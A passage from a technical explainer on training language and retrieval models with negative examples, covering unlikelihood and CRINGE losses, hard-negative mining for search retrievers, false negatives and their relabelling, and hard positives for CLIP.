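| CRINGE, two or more rounds | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The CRINGE loss compares each unwanted token with one alternative drawn from the model's own top predictions. The loss is log(1 + e^(s⁻ − s⁺)), where s⁻ is the logit of the unwanted token and s⁺ is the logit of the alternative. In the toy sum, with logits of 1 for 32 and 2 for 42, a step of size 1 lowers the logit of 32 and raises that of 42 by 0.27 each. These changes become small once the alternative's logit is well above the unwanted token's. The unlikelihood loss raises the logits of all the other tokens in the vocabulary, whereas CRINGE raises only the alternative's. That helps if the model's other top predictions are good, but if the alternative is another wrong answer, such as 33, the loss makes that answer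 more likely.

In later rounds, the model writes new replies, the classifier labels them, and training repeats with the larger dataset. The 99.9% figure should be treated with some caution because the same classifier labelled the toxic replies for training and scored the test, though a separate safety checker gave results in the same direction. On general conversation, where users had marked each reply as good or bad, CRINGE beat the unlikelihood loss by only 0.3 points, 17.8 to 17.5, on a measure of overlap with human replies.

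In *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) tried to avoid naming unwanted tokens by giving GPT-2 a reward equal to the share of its four-token sequences that were not repeats. They alternated between reinforcement learning on that reward, the sequence-level penalty and ordinary training. For the small version of GPT-2 under greedy decoding, this cut repeats to .009, compared with .056 for unlikelihood training alone, with no loss in perplexity. With nucleus sampling, both methods had repeat rates of about .007, which left almost no room for improvement. Such a reward needs only a score for the finished text, so in principle it could also target toxicity or bias, but they tested it only on repetition.

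### What does the job now?

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, still get caught in repetitive loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open models on high-school mathematics contest problems. All of them looped at low temperature, the setting that controls randomness in sampling. Smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family, and models trained to imitate a stronger model looped far more than the model they imitated. The usual remedy is to keep some randomness. For example, the recommended settings for Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, include a temperature of 0.6 and a form of nucleus sampling.

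Newer methods target stock phrases more precisely. *Antislop* (2025) found that some patterns appear more than 1,000 times as often in model output as in human writing. Its sampler checks for listed phrases as the model writes. When one appears, the sampler returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and tries again. A companion method trains the same preference into the model, one token at a time. It suppressed the phrases better than DPO and damaged the writing less. For broader faults, such as insults and contradictions, developers mostly rely on preference pairs and reinforcement learning.

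The unlikelihood loss is now used in training for mathematics, usually as a small addition to another loss. *Offline Learning and Forgetting for Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to failed attempts at a problem. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on correct solutions that the models had given low probability, and added the unlikelihood loss on wrong solutions that the models had given high probability. Those wrong solutions consist largely of ordinary words and correct algebra, which also have high probability and which the loss therefore penalizes most heavily. For this reason, Mu and colleagues gave the loss a weight of only 0.0001.

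At that weight, the penalty made little difference. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, average pass@1 on six benchmarks was 20.2 after training on randomly chosen solutions, 26.2 with the selected correct solutions, and 25.6 with the penalty as well. Adding the penalty lowered the average for a model with seven billion parameters from 38.8 to 37.0. After further reinforcement learning, the smaller model scored 0.6 points higher if it had been trained with the penalty, while the larger one did no better or worse. Results also varied erratically with the penalty's weight. On one contest, the smaller model scored 26.7 at a weight of 0.0001, 15.0 at 0.0003 and 24.8 at 0.0005.

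*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the original loss as a method for earlier, smaller models and modifies it to avoid penalizing harmless tokens. The model first solves a problem. The method then compares each token's probability given the problem alone with its probability when the prompt also tells the model to reason badly, for instance as a careless reasoner. It penalizes only the tokens that the added instruction makes more likely, in proportion to the increase. A full stop is about as likely under either prompt, so it receives almost no penalty.

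They also replace −log(1 − p) with 1/(2 − p), to prevent what they call gradient explosions on near-certain tokens. The original loss grows without limit as p approaches 1, but its gradient with respect to the logit never exceeds 1. The practical problem is that this gradient is largest on near-certain tokens such as commas and spaces. With the new formula, the gradient becomes p(1 − p)/(2 − p)², which shrinks toward 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. It is 0.0025 at a probability of 0.01, 0.11 at 0.5 and 0.07 at 0.9. A further term keeps the model close to its starting point, and without it training broke down after about 120 steps.

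Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, respectively, even though the training used no correct answers. It is less clear that the models improved by learning to avoid particular flaws, because the method worked nearly as well when Pei and colleagues replaced the bad instruction with irrelevant Wikipedia articles.

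## How are hard negatives found, and when do they help?

Developers find hard negatives by looking for wrong items that a model places close to the right one. This matters most in search, where a model called a retriever picks passages for a query from millions that are nearly all irrelevant. Hard negatives have improved search and image recognition, but in some recent experiments they gave no benefit or made results worse. They help most when the labels are reliable, the model is already fairly good, the negatives are only moderately hard, and developers replace them as the model improves.

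### Why random negatives soon teach nothing

Retrieval datasets usually list only correct matches, each a query with a passage that answers it. The other passages in the same training batch can serve as negatives with almost no extra compute, because the model embeds them anyway. In a batch of 1,000 pairs, each query has one correct passage and 999 of these in-batch negatives. They are close to random, so a query about volcanoes is compared mostly with passages on unrelated topics such as football and tax.

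The usual contrastive loss for this setting is InfoNCE. For one query,

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)) ],

where s⁺ is the query's similarity to the right passage, the sum covers the negatives, and sⱼ is the query's similarity to negative j. This is cross-entropy again, with passages in place of tokens and similarities divided by τ in place of logits. The constant τ is the temperature, and a lower temperature magnifies differences in similarity.

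Suppose the temperature is 0.05 and the query has one right passage, one hard negative and one easy one.

| Passage | Similarity | Similarity ÷ 0.05 | Share of the softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | 16 | 0.88 |
| Hard negative | 0.7 | 14 | 0.12 |
| Easy negative | 0.1 | 2 | 0.0000007 |

The loss pushes the query away from each negative in proportion to its share, so the hard negative gets about 163,000 times the push of the easy one. The hard negative alone produces a loss of 0.127, while a thousand negatives like the easy one would together produce a loss of 0.0008.

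Dutta, Nagalapatti and Prabhu (2026), in *HOBIT*, derive the same result from the gradient with respect to the query's embedding, which is

(1/τ) (Σ Pⱼ dⱼ − d⁺).

Here d⁺ is the embedding of the right passage, and the sum is the average embedding of all the passages in the batch, including the right one, weighted by their softmax shares Pⱼ. When the right passage has nearly all of the share, the two terms almost cancel and learning stalls. This happened on MS MARCO, a web-search dataset with about 500,000 training pairs and eight million passages. The retriever's improvement levelled off early with random batches, but continued when the batches were rebuilt in every pass through the data so that each contained hard negatives.

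### How mining developed

The search for hard negatives began in object detection, where a model examines thousands of regions in a photograph and nearly all of them are background. In the 1990s, developers of face detectors trained a model, ran it on photographs without faces, added its false alarms to the negatives and trained it again. They had to pause training for each search. In 2016 Abhinav Shrivastava, Abhinav Gupta and Ross Girshick introduced online hard example mining, which does the search during training. Their network computes the loss on every candidate region in the current images and learns only from those with the highest loss.

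Always choosing the hardest negatives can make training fail. FaceNet, a face-recognition system that Google researchers published in 2015, learned from triplets, each made up of two photographs of one person and one of a stranger. The stranger had to be further from the first photograph than the second photograph was, by a set margin. When the researchers chose the hardest strangers early in training, the model could collapse and map every face to the same point. They therefore used semi-hard negatives, which are further away than the matching photograph but still inside the margin. If the matching photograph is at a distance of 0.5 and the margin is 0.2, a stranger at 0.6 is semi-hard, one at 0.4 is too hard, and one at 0.9 is already far enough away. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search* (2020) also relied on semi-hard negatives, and attributes a major part of its improvement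 to selecting hard negatives within each batch.

A batch is a tiny sample of a large collection, so it will rarely contain the passages most easily confused with the right one. Keyword search can look through the whole collection. Dense Passage Retrieval, a 2020 system from Facebook, added one or two negatives per question using BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula. For the question "Who wrote the music for Jaws?", BM25 might return a passage about the film's director, which shares words with the question but lacks the answer. These negatives are biased because they always share words with the query. A retriever may make quite different mistakes, and those mistakes change during training while a list drawn up beforehand stays fixed.

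ANCE, which Lee Xiong, Chenyan Xiong and colleagues introduced in 2020, finds negatives with the retriever being trained. During training, a second process uses a recent copy of the retriever to re-embed the whole collection, rebuild the index and look up the nearest passages to each training query. It removes the known right answer and uses the rest as new negatives. These match the retriever's current mistakes, at least until the index goes out of date. But repeatedly embedding millions of passages takes a lot of compute, and a good retriever's top results include many unlabelled right answers.

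*NV-Retriever* (Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues, 2024) tries to keep unlabelled right answers out of the negatives. Earlier developers had skipped the first few results or dropped every candidate above a fixed score, but neither rule depends on the labelled passage's score. *NV-Retriever* caps each negative's score at 95% of the labelled passage's score. If the labelled passage scores 0.8, the cap is 0.76, so a candidate at 0.70 stays and one at 0.78 is dropped. If the labelled passage scores only 0.6, the cap is 0.57, and a candidate at 0.70 is dropped too. A separate "teacher" retriever mines the negatives once, before training. This is simpler than ANCE's method, but it doesn't refresh the negatives as the model trains.

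They also compared teachers, using each to find four negatives per question for about 287,000 training examples. The two largest teachers, with seven to eight billion weights, produced the best retrievers. BM25 produced the worst, behind even random negatives, whereas "Dense Passage Retrieval" had found that BM25 negatives worked better than random ones. One possible explanation is that the newer retriever had already trained on a large body of web text and learned not to mistake shared keywords for relevance.

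The cap compares a negative only with the query, whereas Dutta and colleagues also compare it with the right passage. If one negative dominates, the size of the gradient is roughly

(p/τ) √(2(1 − t)),

where p is the negative's share of the softmax and t is its similarity to the right passage. With the earlier share of 0.12 and temperature of 0.05, the gradient has a size of 2.4 if t is 0.5, but only 0.48 if t is 0.98. A near copy of the right passage therefore teaches about a fifth as much, even when it really is wrong, because the pull towards one passage and the push away from the other almost cancel.

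HOBIT builds its batches from passages that are similar to the query, with an adjustable penalty for near copies. It searches only the 500,000 training pairs of MS MARCO, while ANCE searches all eight million passages. On Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, HOBIT beat the best rival batch-building methods by 3.3 and 1.6 points for two models, measured by the share of right passages found in the top ten results. On MS MARCO, it beat them by 0.6 and 1.5 points on a measure of how high the first right passage ranks.

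### Giving harder negatives more weight

*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) samples negatives at random and gives the harder ones more weight, whereas mining changes which negatives the model sees. It multiplies each negative's term in the loss by a weight proportional to exp(βs/τ), where s is the negative's similarity to the query and τ is the temperature, and scales the weights so that they average 1. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary loss, and raising β concentrates the loss on the negatives most similar to the query.

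At a temperature of 0.5, without reweighting, the term for the negative with a similarity of 0.7 is 3.3 times as large as the term for the one at 0.1. Setting β to 1 raises that ratio to 11, and setting it to 2 raises it to 37. Increasing β works much like lowering the temperature for the negatives alone. At a temperature of 0.05, the ratio is already 163,000 without reweighting, so extra weight makes little difference.

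The method also has less room to improve a model that already trains on many negatives. In one test, Robinson and colleagues applied it to MoCo-v2, an image model that keeps 65,536 negatives in memory. Accuracy on CIFAR10, a benchmark of small photographs, rose from 88.08% to 88.47%.

Two later methods that give similar negatives more weight, LLaVE and EGA, did worse than a well-tuned baseline in a controlled comparison. *What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight training strategies on models that embed both text and images. Tuning the learning rate and other basic settings alone raised the average score on 36 datasets from 59.8 to 65.1, where the score is the percentage of queries whose top result is the labelled one. Compared with that stronger baseline, LLaVE scored 63.9 and EGA 64.8. Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores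 to labelling mistakes, which the extra weight amplifies because similarity measures how hard a negative is, not whether its label is right.

Only one method, B3, improved the score by more than 0.2 points. It drops the highest-ranked candidates because they are probably right answers, picks hard negatives from the rest, and puts examples that are hard negatives for one another in the same batch. Li and colleagues then removed its parts one at a time.

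| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tuned baseline with in-batch negatives | 65.1 |
| B3 | 69.0 |
| B3 without mining for each query | 68.8 |
| B3 without dropping probable right answers | 68.4 |
| B3 with random batches | 67.9 |
| B3 with EGA's extra weight on similar negatives | 68.6 |

Mining separate negatives for each query added only 0.2 points. The grouped batches already supply plenty of hard negatives, so the small gain doesn't show that hard negatives are useless here. It does suggest that a developer who builds batches carefully can skip the separate search and lose little performance.

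The best way to build batches remains unsettled. HOBIT scored 65.3 in this comparison, barely above the baseline. In Dutta and colleagues' own test on MS MARCO, performance with B3's fixed batches levelled off as early as with random ones. The MS MARCO test used text search, while this comparison used a mixture of image and text tasks, so the rankings may not carry over to other uses.

### Gains, losses and no change

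The clearest recent support for refreshing the negatives comes from work on adapting a retriever to a new field. *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (Yuksel, Rau and Kamps, 2025) starts from GPL, a 2022 method that needs no human labels. In GPL, a language model writes queries for documents in the new field, and existing retrievers find hard negatives for those queries. A cross-encoder, a slower and more accurate model that reads a query and a passage together, scores the right passage and the negative. The retriever then learns to reproduce the difference between the two scores.

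GPL finds its negatives once, but Yuksel and colleagues searched for new ones every 30,000 training steps, using the retriever as adapted up to that point. Their main measure, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Test | Before adapting | Fixed negatives | Refreshed negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 datasets | 41.8 | 46.4 | 47.7 |
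| Research papers on COVID-19 | 65.1 | 71.6 | 76.0 |
| Natural Questions | 45.6 | 46.7 | 50.4 |
| Retrieving arguments (ArguAna) | 33.9 | 48.3 | 46.4 |

Refreshing helped on 13 of the 14 datasets, and on 9 of 12 in a second benchmark, where the average gain was only 0.6 points. Refreshing more often did not improve the results. On the COVID-19 papers, refreshing every 10,000 steps gave 73.7, a lower score than any of the longer intervals gave. On a dataset of scientific claims, it gave 66.1, slightly below the 66.4 from fixed negatives.

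The cross-encoder also protects this method against bad labels. If a supposed negative does answer the query, the cross-encoder gives it a high score, and the retriever learns to keep it close to the right passage. InfoNCE lacks this protection because it treats every negative as wrong.

*WebFAQ 2.0* (Dinzinger, Topi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of negatives can matter. The researchers collected questions and answers from FAQ pages across the web and mined hard negatives for 1.25 million questions in 20 languages. They used BM25 to find 200 candidates for each question and a stronger model to score them. They then trained the same retriever with a contrastive loss, using either four random negatives per question or the four highest-scoring candidates.

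On MIRACL, a multilingual search benchmark, the retriever averaged 31.9 across six languages before this training. Random negatives raised the average to 40.9, while mined negatives lowered it to 30.8. The English score was 37.2 with random negatives and 23.8 with mined ones. Dinzinger and colleagues attribute the drop to correct answers among the mined negatives. This is plausible because nearly 60% of the pairs concern travel and hospitality, and one hotel's answer about check-in times may also correctly answer a question about another hotel.

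Filtering out the candidates with the highest and lowest scores recovered part of the lost performance, but random negatives still did better overall. Training the retriever to reproduce the stronger model's scores, much as GPL does, beat both kinds of contrastive training on mined negatives in most languages other than English, but English results got worse.

Good filtering doesn't guarantee a gain either. *MMed-Bench-IR* (2026), a benchmark for medical search in several languages, compares a retriever trained with and without ANCE-style negatives, excluding any that scored above 95% of the right passage's score. The mined negatives lowered the overall score by 0.005, which was not statistically significant. They helped slightly on one task and hurt on another. All of the medical training together improved on an existing general model by only 0.022, so the choice of negatives could make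 only a small difference.

The cap did help in *Align Then Adapt* (2026), which trains a small add-on so that a large model can embed the queries while a smaller one embeds the documents. Capped negatives beat both random ones and the uncapped nearest passages at every amount of training data tested. The number of negatives hardly changed the score, which was 53.02 with five per query and 52.66 with 200.

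### What current embedding models use

Google's embedding models add hard negatives only after a first stage of training. *Gemini Embedding* (2025) describes a first stage that uses a very large, noisy collection of web pages and only in-batch negatives. For the second stage, the developers trained a model without hard negatives and used it to find the passages nearest each query. Gemini, Google's general language model and the stronger of the two, then scored how well each passage answered the query. The nearby passages with the lowest scores made the best hard negatives. Adding hard negatives generally improved search on the four datasets tested, but adding too many often led to overfitting and made results worse.

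*Breaking the Modality Barrier* (2025) found that a model that embeds images and text performed better with eight hard negatives per example than with four, but that performance fell with more than eight. The paper attributes the drop to the extra negatives being easy, which diluted the hard ones.

*Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one hard negative per example in many but not all of its tasks, and reports no test of how much these contribute. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which describes a smaller model that learns from Gemini Embedding 2, combines hard negatives with in-batch negatives and "same-tower" negatives, which push queries away from other queries. The original Gemini Embedding was trained without same-tower negatives because they lowered performance on most tasks. EmbeddingGemma 2 also learns to copy its teacher's embeddings of the hard negatives, so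 training gives each hard negative a target position as well as pushing the query away from it.

The relative cap has spread widely since *NV-Embed* (2024) adopted it. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) uses it for searching images of document pages, *NeoMME* (2026) for text and images, and *Saidzoda-Tajik-E5-Large* (2026) for Tajik text.

| Model | Where the hard negatives come from | Cap relative to the right match |
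|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* | Nearest pages according to a separate model | 95% |
| *NeoMME* | For images, 7 of 32 candidates found by its own first-stage version | 98% |
| *Saidzoda-Tajik-E5-Large* | One passage at random from ranks 10 to 50, from a different document | 95% |

Such rules can leave some queries with no hard negative. In the Tajik dataset, 29% of the pairs drawn from its target subjects had no candidate that met every condition, so training used only in-batch negatives for those pairs. For all three models, mining finishes before the training run that uses the negatives. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (2026) is closer to ANCE, with a background process that searches for new negatives during training, about ten times in each pass through the data for text negatives and about five times for image, audio or video negatives.

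Some competitive models are trained without mined hard negatives. *MIMO* (2026), a multilingual retriever trained on translated text with in-batch negatives, clearly outperformed multilingual-e5-large, which has the same architecture. It scored slightly below Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a model of similar size trained with mined negatives on a huge scale. *Yalda-Embedding* (2026), a Persian model, beat the Qwen model on all eight search tasks tested, averaging 0.549 against 0.471. It was trained on in-batch negatives and on the relations between items in a teacher model's embedding space. A teacher can pass on fine distinctions it learned from hard negatives, so the student may still have benefited indirectly from mining.

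## When do hard negatives push apart things that belong together?

Hard negatives push apart things that belong together when a label is wrong, or when the labels are right but the model learns too broad a rule from them. The result in both cases is over-repulsion, where training pushes away right or equivalent items along with the wrong ones. A search engine may learn to rank a good passage low because nobody labelled it as relevant. An image model trained on captions correctly labelled as wrong may learn to reject any reworded caption, including accurate ones. Better labels would help the search engine but not the image model, whose labels were already right.

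### A right answer marked wrong

In the earlier example, a hard negative with a similarity of 0.7 had 12% of the softmax probability when compared with a correct passage at 0.8. Suppose another passage also answers the query but is unlabelled, so it is treated as a negative, and the model gives it a similarity of 0.85. Dividing by a temperature of 0.05 gives 17 for this mislabelled passage and 16 for the labelled one, so the mislabelled passage has a share of e¹⁷/(e¹⁷ + e¹⁶), or 0.73. The loss is 1.31, about ten times the loss from the real hard negative. If both negatives are in the batch, the model is pushed away from the mislabelled passage, which is a correct answer, 20 times as hard as from the real negative.

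If the two correct passages are nearly identical, training hardly moves the query, as explained earlier. But it does move the passages, pulling the labelled one towards the query and pushing the other away, each in proportion to 0.73. This trains the model to rely on some difference between two texts that both answer the question.

A higher temperature reduces this effect. At 0.5, the mislabelled passage gets only 1.35 times the push of the real hard negative. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) calls the choice of temperature a dilemma, because a low temperature spreads embeddings out evenly but breaks up groups of related items, while a higher one lets similar items stay close but spreads embeddings less evenly. The paper traces the problem to a loss that pushes all different items apart, regardless of their meaning.

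Searching harder for negatives makes it more common to label correct passages as negatives. Suppose 20 of the 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO answer a question and annotators labelled one of them. A random unlabelled passage has a 19 in 8.8 million chance of answering the question. But a perfect retriever would rank all 20 first, so its top 19 unlabelled results would all be false negatives.

Hard negatives can push a question away from passages that answer it, because top-ranked passages are often relevant but unlabelled. For *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) read the top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 MS MARCO questions and judged about 70% of them right or highly relevant. For "How many kilohertz in a megahertz", the second-ranked passage explained that kilo means a thousand and mega a million, yet it counted as a negative. *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (2022) gives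 an extreme case from a more fully labelled test set, in which 45 of the top 50 results for one query were relevant.

Qu and colleagues then measured the harm, using a score from 0 to 100 based on how high the first correct passage ranks. Their retriever scored 33.3 without mined negatives and 26.0 with them. When they kept only the mined passages that a cross-encoder classified as irrelevant with high confidence, the score rose to 36.4.

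### Relabelling with language models

Language models can now do much of this checking. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used two of them in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* to check seven datasets with about 680,000 training questions. GPT-4o-mini read each question with its labelled passages and up to 25 hard negatives, and flagged questions with negatives that looked relevant. GPT-4o, which is more accurate and more expensive, then rechecked the flagged questions.

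It found at least one false negative for 326,301 of the 485,823 MS MARCO questions. That is 67%, although the paper puts the figure at 56%. In a dataset of scientific papers, the share was 3%. More than three-quarters of the affected questions had one or two false negatives, so most of their hard negatives were probably labeled correctly.

Thakur and colleagues compared three ways of using these verdicts. The table gives the average NDCG@10 of two retrievers on BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks. One retriever is E5, which has 110 million weights, and the other is built on Qwen2.5-7B.

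| Treatment of questions with false negatives | E5 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 50.8 | 50.4 |
| Delete the whole question | 50.6 | – |
| Delete only the false negatives | 51.1 | 50.2 |
| Relabel the false negatives as right | 51.5 | 51.8 |

Relabelling gave the best averages, and it helped more on the seven datasets whose subjects were absent from training, where E5 rose from 42.5 to 44.5. Deleting the false negatives barely changed the results, even though it also stops training from pushing the model away from them, so most of the benefit of relabelling seems to come from the extra correct answers it supplies.

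Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, used the same seven datasets but applied a narrower test, checking whether each passage contained an answer. An open model, Qwen3-32B, copied out the words in each passage that answered the query, or reported that there were none. It then ranked these snippets by how directly they answered. The researchers relabelled a negative as a right answer if its snippet ranked above the labelled passage's, removed it from the training data as too ambiguous if its snippet ranked lower, and kept it as a hard negative if it had no snippet.

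This raised E5 from 50.8 to 52.1, compared with 51.6 when the model ranked whole passages instead of snippets. Choi and colleagues report that relabelling alone gave only 51.1, and conclude that relabelling and dropping work much better together. The 51.1 figure is doubtful because its component scores on all 16 datasets are identical to those Thakur and colleagues published for deleting the false negatives that GPT-4o-mini had found, which looks like a copying error. Results for a larger retriever based on Mistral-7B are a better guide, and there too relabelling accounted for most of the gain: the retriever scored 54.6 with the original data, 54.7 after dropping ambiguous negatives, 55.1 after relabelling and 55.4 with both.

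Correcting labels with a weak model can do more harm than leaving them alone. When Qwen3-8B did the relabelling instead of the 32B model, E5's score fell to 50.1. Of every ten negatives, the smaller model relabelled 3.1 and dropped 3.9, leaving three, while the larger one relabelled 1.6 and dropped 2.2.

Even the stronger labellers agree only moderately with people. In separate tests, GPT-4o scored 0.39 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.37 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o accepted a passage about *Food & Wine* for a question about which of two other magazines, *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur*, is a food magazine.

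### How much mislabelling is tolerable?

Removing false negatives does not always improve a model. When Thakur and colleagues deleted them, one retriever gained 0.3 points and the other lost 0.2. In the controlled comparison of image-and-text models described earlier, Li and colleagues tried two methods that only filter out probable false negatives. These methods scored 64.3 and 65.0, against 65.1 for the baseline. Li and colleagues point out that such filters also discard useful hard negatives, which can cancel the gain from cleaner labels.

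Unfiltered hard negatives have also improved retrieval results. In *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) report MS MARCO scores of 26.1 with in-batch negatives, 29.9 with keyword-matched negatives and 33.0 with ANCE, which did not filter its negatives. They say RocketQA later reached 37.0 by removing false negatives. This overstates the effect of filtering, because RocketQA also used more in-batch negatives, extra training questions and a different starting model.

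There is some theoretical support for tolerating false negatives. *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?* (Awasthi, Dikkala and Kamath, 2022) considers a simple setting in which random negatives sometimes belong to the same class as the item they are compared with. It proves that adding more negatives does not make the best achievable embeddings any worse for later classification, and supports this with tests on small photographs. *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) found that removing same-class negatives improved results modestly, by 1.5% in one setting and by less where they were rarer. Both results concern random negatives, among which the false ones are scattered. Mining concentrates false negatives among the items with the largest softmax shares, so these results give little reassurance about using unchecked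 top-ranked passages as negatives.

The same amount of label noise can do much more damage in one dataset than in another. *Learning to Retrieve with Weakened Labels* (Sharma, 2025) replaced some right passages with similar wrong ones. With 10% of the labels corrupted, the share of right results found in the top ten fell from 88.8% to 57.7% on MS MARCO, but only from 91.8% to 91.3% on LC-QuAD, a set of questions about facts in Wikidata. This corruption is harsher than a false negative, because training also pulls the query towards a wrong passage.

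### Learning that every change is wrong

Hard negatives can push apart things that belong together even when every label is correct. The best-studied case is CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches an image. CLIP often misses small changes of wording that alter the meaning, so researchers trained it further on captions they had altered to be wrong. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes several of these methods, including NegCLIP, which swaps words and phrases within a caption, and SVLC, which replaces single words using a lookup table or a language model.

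Such training raised scores on tests of whether a model prefers the original caption to an altered one. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) suspected that the models had learned to detect whether a caption had been altered rather than whether it was wrong. They added a hard positive to each test, which is a caption with an equally small change that keeps the meaning. For "cutting board next to pan", the wrong caption replaces "next to" with "far from", and the hard positive replaces it with "near". Another set of captions changes the word order. "The crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door", which is wrong, or "the open door and the crouched cat", which is right.

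The full test has 56,191 images, each with three captions. The table gives results in percent for the replaced words. The last column shows how often the model ranked the wrong caption between the two right ones, and so treated captions with the same meaning differently.

| Model | Original beats wrong caption | Both right captions beat it | Wrong caption in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 |
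| DAC-LLM (SVLC's wrong captions plus new descriptions) | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
| CLIP plus hard negatives | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| CLIP plus hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

DAC-LLM's 26-point gain over CLIP shrank to two points when the test also required it to match images with hard positives, which are accurate rewordings of the original captions. People got 97% right on both measures. DAC-LLM's average match score was 0.131 for hard positives, slightly lower than the 0.134 for wrong captions. Its average for the original captions was 0.160, down from CLIP's 0.234, which could cause trouble for developers who use such scores to filter training data.

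Every altered caption the model saw during training was wrong, so it could reduce the loss just by learning to spot alterations. The data had no examples in which "near" was an acceptable substitute for "next to".

Hard-negative training doesn't always make models more oversensitive. Kamath and colleagues write that it did in almost all cases, but their figures show a rise over CLIP in 10 of 14 comparisons. The largest rises were in the four models that used SVLC's wrong captions. Kamath and colleagues' own model, trained only on hard negatives, was slightly less oversensitive than CLIP to replaced words but more oversensitive to changed word order.

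To teach the model which changes alter a caption's meaning and which don't, Llama 2 was used to write one hard positive for each of 591,753 training captions. Adding these to training lowered the score on the usual test of replaced words by 4.9 points but raised it by 2.3 on the test that includes hard positives. On word order, the gain was only 0.6. Training on hard positives without hard negatives taught the model the opposite mistake, that changes never matter, and lowered its usual score on replaced words to 58.5, below CLIP's.

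The fix also generalised less well than the problem did from one type of change to another. A model trained on both kinds of example for word order alone scored 51.6 on replaced words, compared with 58.0 for the model trained on both types of change. Looser paraphrases were not a good substitute, since adding them to SVLC left its score on replaced words almost unchanged, at 45.0, and cut its score on word order from 61.6 to 45.4.

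In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) found hints of a similar shortcut in language models that answer questions about images. LLaVA-NeXT was trained only on questions whose right answer was "left" or "right", so "above" and "below" appeared only in wrong answers. Its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 78.8% on an outside benchmark that required choosing between "above" and "below", so it had learned something general about position. But on questions that mixed in the other directions, its accuracy when "above" or "below" was right fell from 46.3% to 41.5%. Both results could be explained if the model had learned to reject words it saw only in wrong answers, but the fall amounts to about two questions out of 41, and Chodavarapu didn't test this explanation directly.

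The same study gives a reason not to blame hard negatives for every side effect. An older model, LLaVA-1.5, began to answer "yes" too often when asked whether an object was in an image. On the hardest questions, its share of "yes" answers rose from 43% to 62% after training with hard negatives, but it also rose to 59% after training on the right answers alone.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

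Most remedies treat wrong labels. Only matched positives, such as the reworded captions, directly treat a rule that is too broad.

| Remedy | Main extra cost | Effect on wrong labels | Effect on too broad a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score cap | Almost none if mining already produces the scores | Removes high-scoring false negatives and some real hard negatives | None |
| Filtering with a stronger model | One reading of every candidate | Removes most false negatives if the model is accurate | None |
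| Relabelling | As for filtering, usually with a large language model | Turns false negatives into extra right answers | Little |
| Soft labels | None, or a teacher's score for every candidate | Weakens the push against false negatives | Little |
| Matched positives | One equivalent version of each example | None | Treats it, for the types of change covered |

The obvious place to start is the 95% score cap described earlier, which would drop the mislabelled passage at 0.85. When Choi and colleagues tried this cap, E5 rose from 50.8 to 51.1, matching what Thakur and colleagues achieved by using GPT-4o to delete false negatives. *RzenEmbed* (2025) uses a related rule, suited to near copies, that ignores any negative too similar to the right passage.

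Applying one rule to every query will miss some false negatives and discard some good hard negatives. In *RRRA*, Kim (2025) therefore trained a small add-on to estimate how likely each negative is to be false for its query. On Natural Questions, choosing negatives with these estimates put a correct passage first for 63.3% of questions, compared with 59.7% for SimANS, a rule-based method. The two methods were almost level when a correct passage anywhere in the top 100 results counted.

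Relabelling costs more but is still affordable for a dataset of this size. MS MARCO passages average 57 tokens, so 25 passages for each question come to about 690 million tokens. At the prices Thakur and colleagues list, reading them all once with GPT-4o-mini costs about $400, and a second reading of the flagged questions with GPT-4o costs about $2,800. Instructions and the models' written reasoning would add to both costs.

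Soft labels change the target instead of the data. The push against a passage is proportional to its softmax share minus its target share. The mislabelled passage has a target of 0, so the difference is 0.73. Label smoothing, which gives every negative a small target, helps only a little here, since a target of 0.1 reduces the difference to 0.63. A teacher model that rates both passages equally would set the target at 0.5 and reduce the difference to 0.23.

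Sharma's method, label weakening, needs no teacher model. It stops treating a passage as wrong once the model being trained gives that passage a high enough probability. With half the MS MARCO labels corrupted, it still found 81.2% of the right results, compared with 63.2% for label smoothing and 15.1% for the ordinary loss. With clean labels, all three scored between 88% and 90%. The method can leave the model's confident mistakes uncorrected, so Sharma set a high threshold and updated the list of exempt passages only once per pass through the data.

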